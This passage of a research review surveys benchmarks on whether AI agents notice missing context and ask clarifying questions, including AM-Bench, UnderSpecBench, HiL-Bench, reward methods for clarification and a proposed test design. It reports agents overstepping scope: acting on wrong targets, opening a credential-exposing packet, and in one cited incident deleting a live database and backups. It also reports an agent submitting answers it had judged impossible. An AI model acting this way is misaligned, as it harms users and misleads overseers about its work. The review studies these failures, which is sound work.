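### When nobody answers

The simulated users in these tests could supply the missing detail. In AM-Bench, from October 2026, agents could ask questions but got no replies. Huang and colleagues chose this design so that the results wouldn't depend on how a particular simulated user responds.

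The benchmark has 48 practical tasks, such as setting file permissions or transcribing audio. Each has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. "Context" again has a narrow meaning, but it differs from Pu and colleagues' usage. Here it means the inputs, sources and operating details that an agent needs to produce and submit the result, including the data files that LHAW classes as inputs.

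Huang and colleagues combined five models with four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tool calls. Each combination ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counts as completed if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, as compliant if the agent stayed within the restrictions of the complete version, and as successful if it was both completed and compliant.

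| Version | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not listed |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
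| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The 12.5% success rate on requests with a missing goal isn't a fair measure of the agents' judgment. One of these requests contains an input file name and a list of prohibited actions, but no instruction for what to do with the file. The sensible response is to ask and wait, but that counts as an unsuccessful run if no reply comes. How often the agents asked a question is better evidence. They did so in fewer than a third of the runs, even though many of these requests contained no real task.

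Huang and colleagues examined 141 goal-missing runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of them, the agent broke no restriction and left the task unfinished. It had asked a question in only 55 of those 112, so an unfinished task didn't necessarily mean that the agent had decided to wait.

Agents searched when context was missing. They used about 107,000 tokens per run with the complete request, 166,000 when context was missing and 181,000 when it was ambiguous. Sometimes they could still work out the answer. For example, the incomplete versions of a sales report task no longer identify the authoritative source, but one tool is still called "task_read_primary_data". Under the usual definition, context isn't missing if the agent can infer it from a tool's name.

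The scoring was also strict about procedure. In a run with ambiguous constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had not listed the tools as required and had opened the wrong dashboard. The report might still have satisfied a user who wanted nothing else.

Models that did well with complete requests didn't necessarily do well with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on the complete versions, about 84%, but averaged 17.0% on the incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had about 82% on the complete versions and 24.8% on the incomplete ones.

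Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. For example, a failed run in which the agent asked a question counted as two thirds of a success if that agent succeeded in two of three runs on the complete version. This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, from 19.4% to 29.1% for missing context, and from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that one reply supplies everything missing and that the agent did no harm before asking. Success still stayed far below 76.5%, mainly because agents asked no question in most runs.

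### Rules that the agent had no sign of

When the constraints were missing, every finished run broke them. Only 4.7% of runs complied, and none of those finished. But breaking a rule that the agent had no hint of is weak evidence against it, and at least one of these requests encouraged the agent to break the rule.

In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles or a "validation packet", and the description of the packet's tool warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing. The tool now offers the complete validation packet for the task. An agent that opens the packet has done what the user asked, and a careful human assistant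 would probably have opened it too.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to draft the incomplete versions. The model's instructions allowed this kind of encouragement, so other tasks may contain it too. LHAW, by contrast, excludes tasks that became different but complete requests when a detail was removed.

In defense of AM-Bench's scoring, the credentials are exposed whoever is to blame, so the result is useful for deciding who should prevent the harm. Huang and colleagues advise users to state their restrictions first, because agents rarely ask about them. An administrator could also lock the packet, which would protect it even if the agent didn't detect a problem.

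Seeing credentials in the opened packet gives the agent a sign of the problem, and it could then stop, leave them unused and tell the user. Whether it does so would be a fair test of its judgment, but opening the packet already counts as a violation, so the compliance score doesn't distinguish an agent that reports the problem from one that carries on.

The versions with ambiguous constraints are somewhat better evidence. In these, the meeting request still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but leaves the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. An agent that reads this knows that something nearby may be off limits. Across all the tasks, agents complied in 46.6% of such runs and asked in 5.8%. However, the tool descriptions still presented the packet as part of the final submission, so the agents had some reason to open it.

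### Acting on the wrong target

An agent is more clearly at fault if it can see that several objects fit the request and picks one without asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It has 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old code branches, undoing a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each one on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior.

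Each request has 32 versions, for 2,208 in all. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. A vague version might refer only to "the old one" when several objects are old. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behavior come from the wording. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

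Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped in one of these ways in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, and in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs.

How clearly the request identified its target affected the results most. When the request named the target exactly, agents acted correctly and within scope in 67.9% of the runs where they took an action. With the vaguest references, that fell to 8.6%, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs where they acted. They still acted in 59.5% of all runs with the vaguest references, compared with 70.9% when the target was clear. Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, probably because an agent can often infer what to do when the target is clear.

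How much harm a mistake could do had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared system. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, ask their models to take more care when an action is hard to reverse.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but the pattern was less regular when the action became unclear. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level and in 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent with several candidate branches has an obvious question to ask, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing specific to ask about.

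The models were small or are no longer current, so newer ones may be more careful. The agents also acted without human approval, which makes the test harsher than conditions in many workplaces. But companies do run agents this way. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent working on a test version of the system reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

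Requiring approval for every action is a weak safeguard, since Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues quote. A question about which of two databases to delete is harder to answer without thinking.

### How the harness affects asking

How often a model asks for clarification can depend on the harness it runs in. In UnderSpecBench, a small OpenAI coding model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after describing what it would do, without doing the task or asking a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they didn't test this by adding or removing the tool.

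In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. NullClaw accounted for nearly all the variation between harnesses. Excluding it, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. NullClaw's effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%).

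A developer can change how often an agent asks questions by rewriting its instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) compared several harnesses on tasks from HiL-Bench, a set of problems that an agent can't solve without help from a person. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity all have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases, the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to carrying out the work. A low rate of questions may therefore result more from a rule in the harness than from the model failing to notice missing context.

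Trinh and colleagues then added detailed advice on when and how to ask, and a second tool for asking questions. Pass@3 rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, and from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Telling Codex that it would fail unless it asked had the largest effect on it, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording did little for Claude Code, which tended to infer answers from the existing code. A rule against such inferences helped it more.

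That rule suits a benchmark in which only a person knows the crucial facts. In ordinary work, it would make the agent ask about things it could find by reading the code. The advice also stressed the importance of asking, much as the note in LHAW did, so the higher scores reflect what the agents can do after a strong reminder. Even then, every combination scored well below what it achieved with full information. The agents asked mostly relevant questions but missed many of the gaps.

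## HiL-Bench, training models to ask, and the rise in scores during 2026

The tasks in *HiL-Dynamics* come from HiL-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026 by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models in April, solves 38% of the tasks in the December ranking, and the top model solves 80%. The difference might mean that models have learned to notice missing context, but that depends on what the tasks require and what else could have raised the scores.

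### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) starts from 150 software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks in BIRD, where an agent answers a question by writing a database query in SQL. Annotators removed facts from each task, made them vague or contradicted them. The 300 tasks have 1,131 of these gaps, or about 3.8 each.

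Missing information accounts for 42% of the gaps, as in a request for the number of "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a reference to "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics about northern California schools names schools in southern California. These requests seem complete, but they leave unclear which statement the user wants the agent to follow.

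These gaps test recognition only if the agent can't fill them by itself. The rules therefore exclude any value that an experienced developer might guess, such as three retries or port 8080, and any value that appears in the code, the data or the documentation. The annotators also collapsed each software project's change history so that an agent couldn't find the answer there. Each gap needs one exact answer, and learning one answer must not reveal another. Reviewers checked every task in five or six rounds. In trial runs, reference models that couldn't ask questions had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. This standard is much stricter than that of AM-Bench, where a tool's name sometimes revealed the missing source.

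Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. A request about "overcrowded" schools looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds no record of overcrowding. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

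Agents ask questions through a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the agent receives the exact answer. Otherwise it receives only the words "irrelevant question". Asking for "more details" therefore gets no information, and a question that covers two gaps gets at most one answer.

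In a comparison with human labels, the tool recognized 91% of the valid questions and rejected about one in eleven. A real colleague would rarely reject that many and would usually answer both parts of a two-part question, so agents might do somewhat better with a person. But a colleague might also not know the answer, which never happens in HiL-Bench.

### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench has a score for the questions themselves, separate from whether the agent solves the task. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

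Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which is too high for an agent that makes someone read 46 useless questions.

An agent that asks one good question and stops has 100% precision and 20% recall, so it scores 33.3%. That is more than twice the other agent's score, although it learned one fact instead of four. Both agents will fail the task, because a correct solution requires all five facts. Ask-F1 also counts a question as relevant even if the agent has already asked about the same gap, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating a good question.

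### The first results

Trinh and colleagues tested four models in SWE-agent, an openly available harness. The table shows pass@3 when the models had full information and when they had to ask for it. The last three columns describe the questions the models asked.

| Model | Tasks | Full information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
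| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
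| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, though each task has about four gaps, so it had little chance of succeeding. Every model did worse on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on their extensive knowledge of common engineering practice, whereas an odd term in a hospital's database is easier to recognize as undefined.

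The steep drop in solved tasks looks worse than the recall figures because the agent needs every answer to solve a task. If a task has four gaps and an agent has a 61% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases. With an 80% chance of finding each gap, those figures would rise to 41% for one attempt and 79% for three, so a moderate improvement in noticing gaps can double the pass@3 score.

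### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of mistake. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without expressing doubt. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for all badges. In another, the documentation stated that the database had no column for economic resilience, but the agent wrote a query that used one. Giving these models the question tool hardly changed their mistakes, because they rarely recognized a need for it.

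Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more, averaging 6.6 questions per database task, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, used up to five times as many tokens as the other models, and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. In *HiL-Bench*, a post on Scale's website, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) argue that GPT models need to learn to detect uncertainty, Claude to act on it, and Gemini to ask precisely.

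The evidence about Claude is thinner than this summary suggests. It is mainly that Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of one category of failures. That category contained only 20 database runs, so the figure represents nine runs, all from the condition in which Claude had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, Claude did this in 8 of 20 runs, GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 of 34 and Gemini in 11 of 35, so the rates differed little.

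Trinh and colleagues regard the patterns as stable properties of each model family, which fits the GPT models fairly well. But the precision of Claude's questions was half as high on software tasks as on database tasks, and Gemini's average number of questions fell from 6.6 to 2.7, so the kind of task matters too.

### Training a model on HiL-Bench

If models ask poorly because their training never rewarded asking, a suitable reward should help. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on 120 tasks from one domain. They then evaluated it on 30 new tasks from each domain.

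Ask-F1 would make a poor reward because it arrives only once, at the end of a run, and doesn't show which questions helped. The researchers instead gave the model 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the run, they added points equal to the share of gaps the model had found. In a task with four gaps, a model that asks five questions and finds three gaps earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75, or 1.45 points, while a model that asks nothing earns 0.

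This reward favors asking quite freely. With four gaps, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Another question therefore raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task.

The table shows the results from a chart in Scale's copy of the paper, *HiL Bench*. The transfer column gives the score after training only on the other kind of task.

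| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Ask-F1, transfer | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 18% | 46% | 30% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 12% | 1% | 7% |

With 30 test tasks in each domain, the gains in pass@3 mean that the model solved about four more database tasks and two more software tasks. The gains in Ask-F1 are better supported because 30 tasks contain more than 100 gaps. Both precision and recall improved, so the model did not just learn to ask more questions.

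Trinh and colleagues consider the transfer between domains their strongest evidence that the model learned the general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. A more modest explanation fits equally well. Both domains use the same question tool, and every task in both has several gaps, so a model that learned to ask narrow questions, one gap at a time, because this tool rewards them would also improve in the other domain. Telling these explanations apart would require some tasks with no gaps, where the model should ask no questions, and the training included none.

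### Rewarding the value of the reply

Trinh and colleagues' reward depends on a list of gaps that people prepared by hand. Three other projects from 2026 estimate how useful a question is, each in a different way. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method for questions about documents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) work with simulated customer service in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports. The table gives the main result of each project. The lower score for CIGAsk is without its two special rewards. For the other two methods, it is the score without clarifying questions.

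| Method | What it rewards | Measure | Lower score | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Replies that make the right answer likelier, and asking only when a question is ambiguous | F1 of answers about financial tables | 68.3 | 79.5 |
| Information gain | Replies that make the customer's true goal likelier | Customer-service tasks completed | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| CLARITI | Questions that are new, specific, answerable and important | Software issues fixed | 22.4% | 36.8% |

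CIGAsk separates how to ask from when to ask. To score a question, a frozen copy of the model reads the conversation with and without the user's reply and computes the probability of the correct answer in each case. For example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model asks which period the user means, and the user replies "as of December 31, 2019". If this raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%, the reward is 0.3 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.42. If the model asks for "more context" and the user only repeats the question, the probability doesn't change and the reward is zero. Specification uncertainty uses the same comparison, but in CIGAsk the trainer already knows the correct answer.

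The other reward depends on when the model asks. The model gains 0.3 points for asking when a question is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking when it is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear. The next table shows what each reward contributed for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rewards used, besides the final answer | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
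| Value of the reply | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Timing | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding only the final answer produced a model that hardly ever asked for clarification. Prompting the original model to choose between asking and answering did not work well either, because it asked for clarification more often on clear questions (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%).

The 26% in the last row is a more serious weakness than it looks, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues got better results when they applied the method to another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones.

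Training with CIGAsk also needs a reliable simulated user, because good questions earn no reward if the user's replies mislead the model. F1 reached 79.5 when GPT-4o played the user, but only 67.7 when a 3-billion-parameter model did. In a check of eight conversations, the small model gave a reply that matched the user's intent only once.

### Asking during a task and before it

Deng and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and add a small second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that follows the agent's work. After each tool call, this model can ask the customer a question. Its reward is how much the question and reply raise the average log-probability of the words that describe the customer's true goal. Asking nothing earns 0 and a distracting exchange can earn less, so the model has a reason to stay silent. The simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because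 otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague requests.

Success across five agents rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly. These differences come from few tasks. For a typical agent, the gain was fewer than two of the 115 shop tasks and about three of the 50 airline tasks. The airline result is still encouraging because the training used only shop tasks.

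The success rate of one agent, Qwen3-8B, rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. It reached only 18% when the agent was given the complete request in advance, so most of the agent's failures were not caused by missing context, and better questions could help only a little.

The two methods use different models for scoring. Deng and colleagues use the model under training because they think the reward should reflect that model's own uncertainty. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy so that the standard doesn't shift as the model changes. Scoring with the model under training instead lowered their F1 from 79.5 to 60.7. Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily without a frozen copy, so the problem may depend on the rest of the setup, but freezing the scorer seems the safer choice.

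CLARITI asks all its questions before a separate agent starts repairing the program. Its reward has four equal parts. Three parts penalize a set of questions if the bug report already contains the answers, if the questions are generic or repeat each other, or if even the complete report doesn't contain the answers. The fourth weights each question by how strongly that type of information predicted success in earlier runs, with a weight of 0.34 for a question about an error message and 0.065 for one about an external document.

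Agents fixed 36.8% of issues when CLARITI asked the questions, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked them, and 41.6% when given the complete report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe CLARITI's result as 88% of full performance. Without questions, agents fixed 22.4%, so CLARITI recovered 75% of the loss caused by the incomplete report. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1, so the user had fewer to answer for about the same result.

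When the reward didn't account for whether a user could answer the questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than with no questions at all. Even with the full method, only 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the complete report.

All of these rewards require someone to know the missing information during training, whether as a list of gaps, a correct answer, a customer's goal or a complete report. Researchers can get this information by hiding parts of complete tasks. They can't do this with a preference that nobody wrote down, so these methods can teach a model about it only if similar preferences appear in the training tasks.

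### The ranking in December 2026

Scale continued to test new models after April. On 5 December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* included these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
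| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3% |

In the paper, GPT-5.3 Codex had a pass@3 of 4% over all tasks and an Ask-F1 of 28%. Its score in the ranking is 4.3%, so the ranking must use pass@3. The margins of error at the top are about four percentage points, so the order of the first three models means little.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@3 of 24% in the paper and has 38.3% in the December ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.3 Codex's score didn't change. The commentary beside the ranking still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%. Since the model's name is the same, Scale most likely changed something about the test and reran some models. If so, differences between the paper's scores and December's could reflect changes in the test as well as progress in models. Within the December ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 still scores twice as high as Claude Opus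 4.6.

Scores also rose across developers. MiniMax's models went from 6.3% for M2.5 to 65.7% for M3.1 Flash, and OpenAI's from 9.7% for GPT-5.4 to 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise wasn't steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 (35.3%) scores lower than Opus 4.7 (41.7%). General ability grew over the same period, so these reversals suggest that asking well depends on something more specific in the training.

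Meta, which develops the Muse models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025, according to the article *Life After Llama*. That financial interest is a good reason to want outside confirmation of first place. It casts little doubt on the general rise in scores, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from other companies and score almost as high.

### Possible reasons for the higher scores

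Some of the rise almost certainly comes from models asking better questions. Models that couldn't ask failed nearly all of these tasks, and the leading models of early 2026 could already solve most of them with full information, so a general gain in coding skill could not by itself have lifted Claude's score from 38% to 77%. But Scale used models from that time to check that the missing information couldn't be guessed. A stronger model may guess some of it, and only new runs without the question tool would show how much.

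Models' ability to notice gaps has probably improved less than their scores have. By the earlier calculation, an increase in recall from 61% to 80% is enough to raise pass@3 from 36% to 79%. Users also rarely get three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability, a model with a pass@3 of 77% would succeed on a single attempt 39% of the time.

Pass@3 also doesn't penalize questions. An agent that asked 50 questions per task could lead the ranking if it found all the gaps, even with a very low Ask-F1. The higher scores are therefore evidence of better recall, but they don't show that newer models are better at avoiding unnecessary questions.

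According to Scale Labs, the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should use the question tool when it can't resolve something itself. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find gaps once someone has suggested that there may be some. The Codex experiments in *HiL-Dynamics* showed that such advice can have a large effect. Training models to follow instructions about asking could raise their HiL-Bench scores without making them more likely to ask unprompted.

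Training on the public tasks could also have contributed to the rise. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks and keeps 100 private, but the ranking doesn't score the two sets separately. The leading scores appear to combine them, because they correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300. Muse Wonder 1.0's score of 79.67%, for example, is 239 tasks. If it solved all 200 public tasks, it solved 39% of the private ones, which is about Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate. The published figures therefore can't exclude even the extreme possibility that the whole rise occurred on public tasks.

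Nothing indicates that this happened, and a developer wouldn't need to memorize answers to benefit. Trinh and colleagues more than doubled a model's Ask-F1 on new database tasks by training it on 120 similar ones. Training a model on the 200 public tasks would probably raise its score on the private tasks too. The model would have gained a real skill, but that skill might not extend beyond technical work with several gaps per task and a tool that answers only narrow questions. It might not help with a request as different as a runner's for a marathon plan.

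Results from other tests are mixed. In *EarthRecord*, where the model has no one to ask, Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar improvement, recognizing insufficient evidence far more reliably than the older Gemini 3 Flash. But GLM-5.3, which scores 58.3% on HiL-Bench, did less well in AM-Bench, where it often neither finished a task with no stated goal nor asked a question.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a more indirect comparison, tracks whether agents behave consistently and can predict their own failures. It found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but their ability to tell which tasks they would solve improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. Agents can fail for many reasons other than missing context, so these results don't contradict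 the rise in HiL-Bench scores. But they make it risky to assume that an agent that has learned to ask for a database threshold will also recognize other limits of its knowledge.

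## How to test whether a model notices absent context

HiL-Bench scores don't show whether newer models would notice missing context unprompted, because every task has gaps and the agent knows that someone can fill them. Testing this also requires tasks with nothing missing and some runs in which nobody offers help. Existing benchmarks each have some of these features, so the design below mostly combines methods researchers have already tried.

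### Matched versions of each task

Suppose a user asks an agent to bill a client for 12 hours of work at €83.50 an hour. Deleting the rate creates a minimal pair, two versions of a task that differ only in whether one needed piece of information is present. An agent that asks a question in both versions is cautious in general and hasn't shown that it noticed the missing rate. Two more versions can test whether the agent asks about the right things.

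| Version | What the agent receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The rate is in the request | Write the invoice |
| Missing | The rate appears nowhere | Ask for the rate |
| Findable | The rate is in a contract in the same folder | Read the contract |
| Harmless omission | The request gives the rate but not the font | Write the invoice |

Matched versions also reduce a problem found in some of the probing experiments, where word counts alone could distinguish complete from incomplete tasks. A word-count classifier is still worth running on any new test. Harmless omissions also help, because without them the shorter version would always be the incomplete one.

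Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, included harmless omissions in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. An operator knows facts that the request and the records leave out. Some of these facts change the best plan, and many of those have a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't change it. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The best routes change if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, because the best plan already brings vehicle 2 back by then.

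A program calculates which facts matter. For each fact, it considers the situation with and without it and looks for the plan that does least badly in the worse of the two. If one plan is best in both, the agent loses nothing by not knowing the fact. This separates facts that change the best plan from facts that only worsen the outcome. In a candy-blending task, the true price of maltose changes the best blend. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking about it can't improve the plan.

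The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, and 32 to 41% of the twins. This slight preference disappeared on a group of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. The test is harsh, though, because the agent has no particular reason to doubt the 11:40 return time that the records give for vehicle 1, and the simulated operator won't answer a question that covers more than three objects.

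### Checking the tasks before the test

An agent that fails a task with all the facts will probably fail for the same reason when some are missing, so it has to be able to solve the complete version. Tang and colleagues ran every model with all the facts supplied. They scored each plan by its loss, which is 1 if the plan can't be carried out and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan. Average losses were between 0.03 and 0.26 with all the facts, and between 0.60 and 0.98 when the models had to ask for missing ones. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 on the 17 larger tasks even with every fact, so its failures on those tasks are weak evidence about how well it asks questions.

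The incomplete version of a task has to be unsolvable without help. A researcher can first check this by reading the materials. Huang and colleagues' instructions for AM-Bench were to compare the requests, tool names, descriptions and error messages of the complete and incomplete versions to see what information remained. Trial runs in which the agent can't ask questions are a stronger check, but a researcher needs 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Pooling runs from many tasks reduces the number needed per task, but the result then describes the average task.

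These runs can also expose memorized tasks. A model that saw a public benchmark in training can still know a detail that was later deleted from it. If an agent bills the client at €83.50 without being told the rate, it has probably seen the task before. *HiL Bench* uses SWE-Bench Pro instead of the older SWE-bench Verified because leading models had memorized many of the older problems. A private set of tasks offers further protection if its scores are reported separately from those on the public set. The trial runs also need to be repeated as models improve.

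### Varying the hints

The wording of a request can hint that information is missing. For example, "Bill the client for 12 hours at the agreed rate" mentions a rate that the agent doesn't have, and deleting "at the agreed rate" removes the hint. The instructions can also contain a hint, such as a note that the user is available to answer questions. Running each incomplete task with and without each hint gives four conditions. The agent should have the same tool for asking questions in all four, so that any difference in its behavior comes from the hints.

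A developer could use the comparison to decide what to fix. If an agent asks for the rate only when a note mentions the user, a better standing instruction may be enough. If it asks only when the request mentions a rate, it needs to get better at inferring what an invoice requires. An agent that bills at an invented rate in all four conditions probably needs more training.

Most agent benchmarks in this report include a note about asking questions. Wen and colleagues did not warn their research agents that a question might lack details, so their finding that agents usually missed the gap is better evidence of unprompted behavior. HiL-Bench bans placeholders such as "TODO" because they would make the gaps too obvious. A separate condition with a few placeholders would still be useful, because an agent that overlooks even those has a more basic problem.

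### Scoring each step

Each of the four steps of recognition needs its own score:

- **Noticing:** how much more often the agent mentions a gap in the missing version than in the complete one.
- **Identifying:** how often it names the rate when it mentions a gap.
- **Judging:** how often it opens the contract when the rate is there, and turns to the user when it isn't.
- **Acting:** how often it asks before sending the invoice, or marks the rate as an assumption in a draft.

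Runs in which the agent does nothing need closer inspection, because the agent may not have noticed that context was missing. Ji and colleagues sort these runs by whether the agent asked a clarifying question, refused, deferred or returned an empty output. The user learns what to supply only from a clarifying question.

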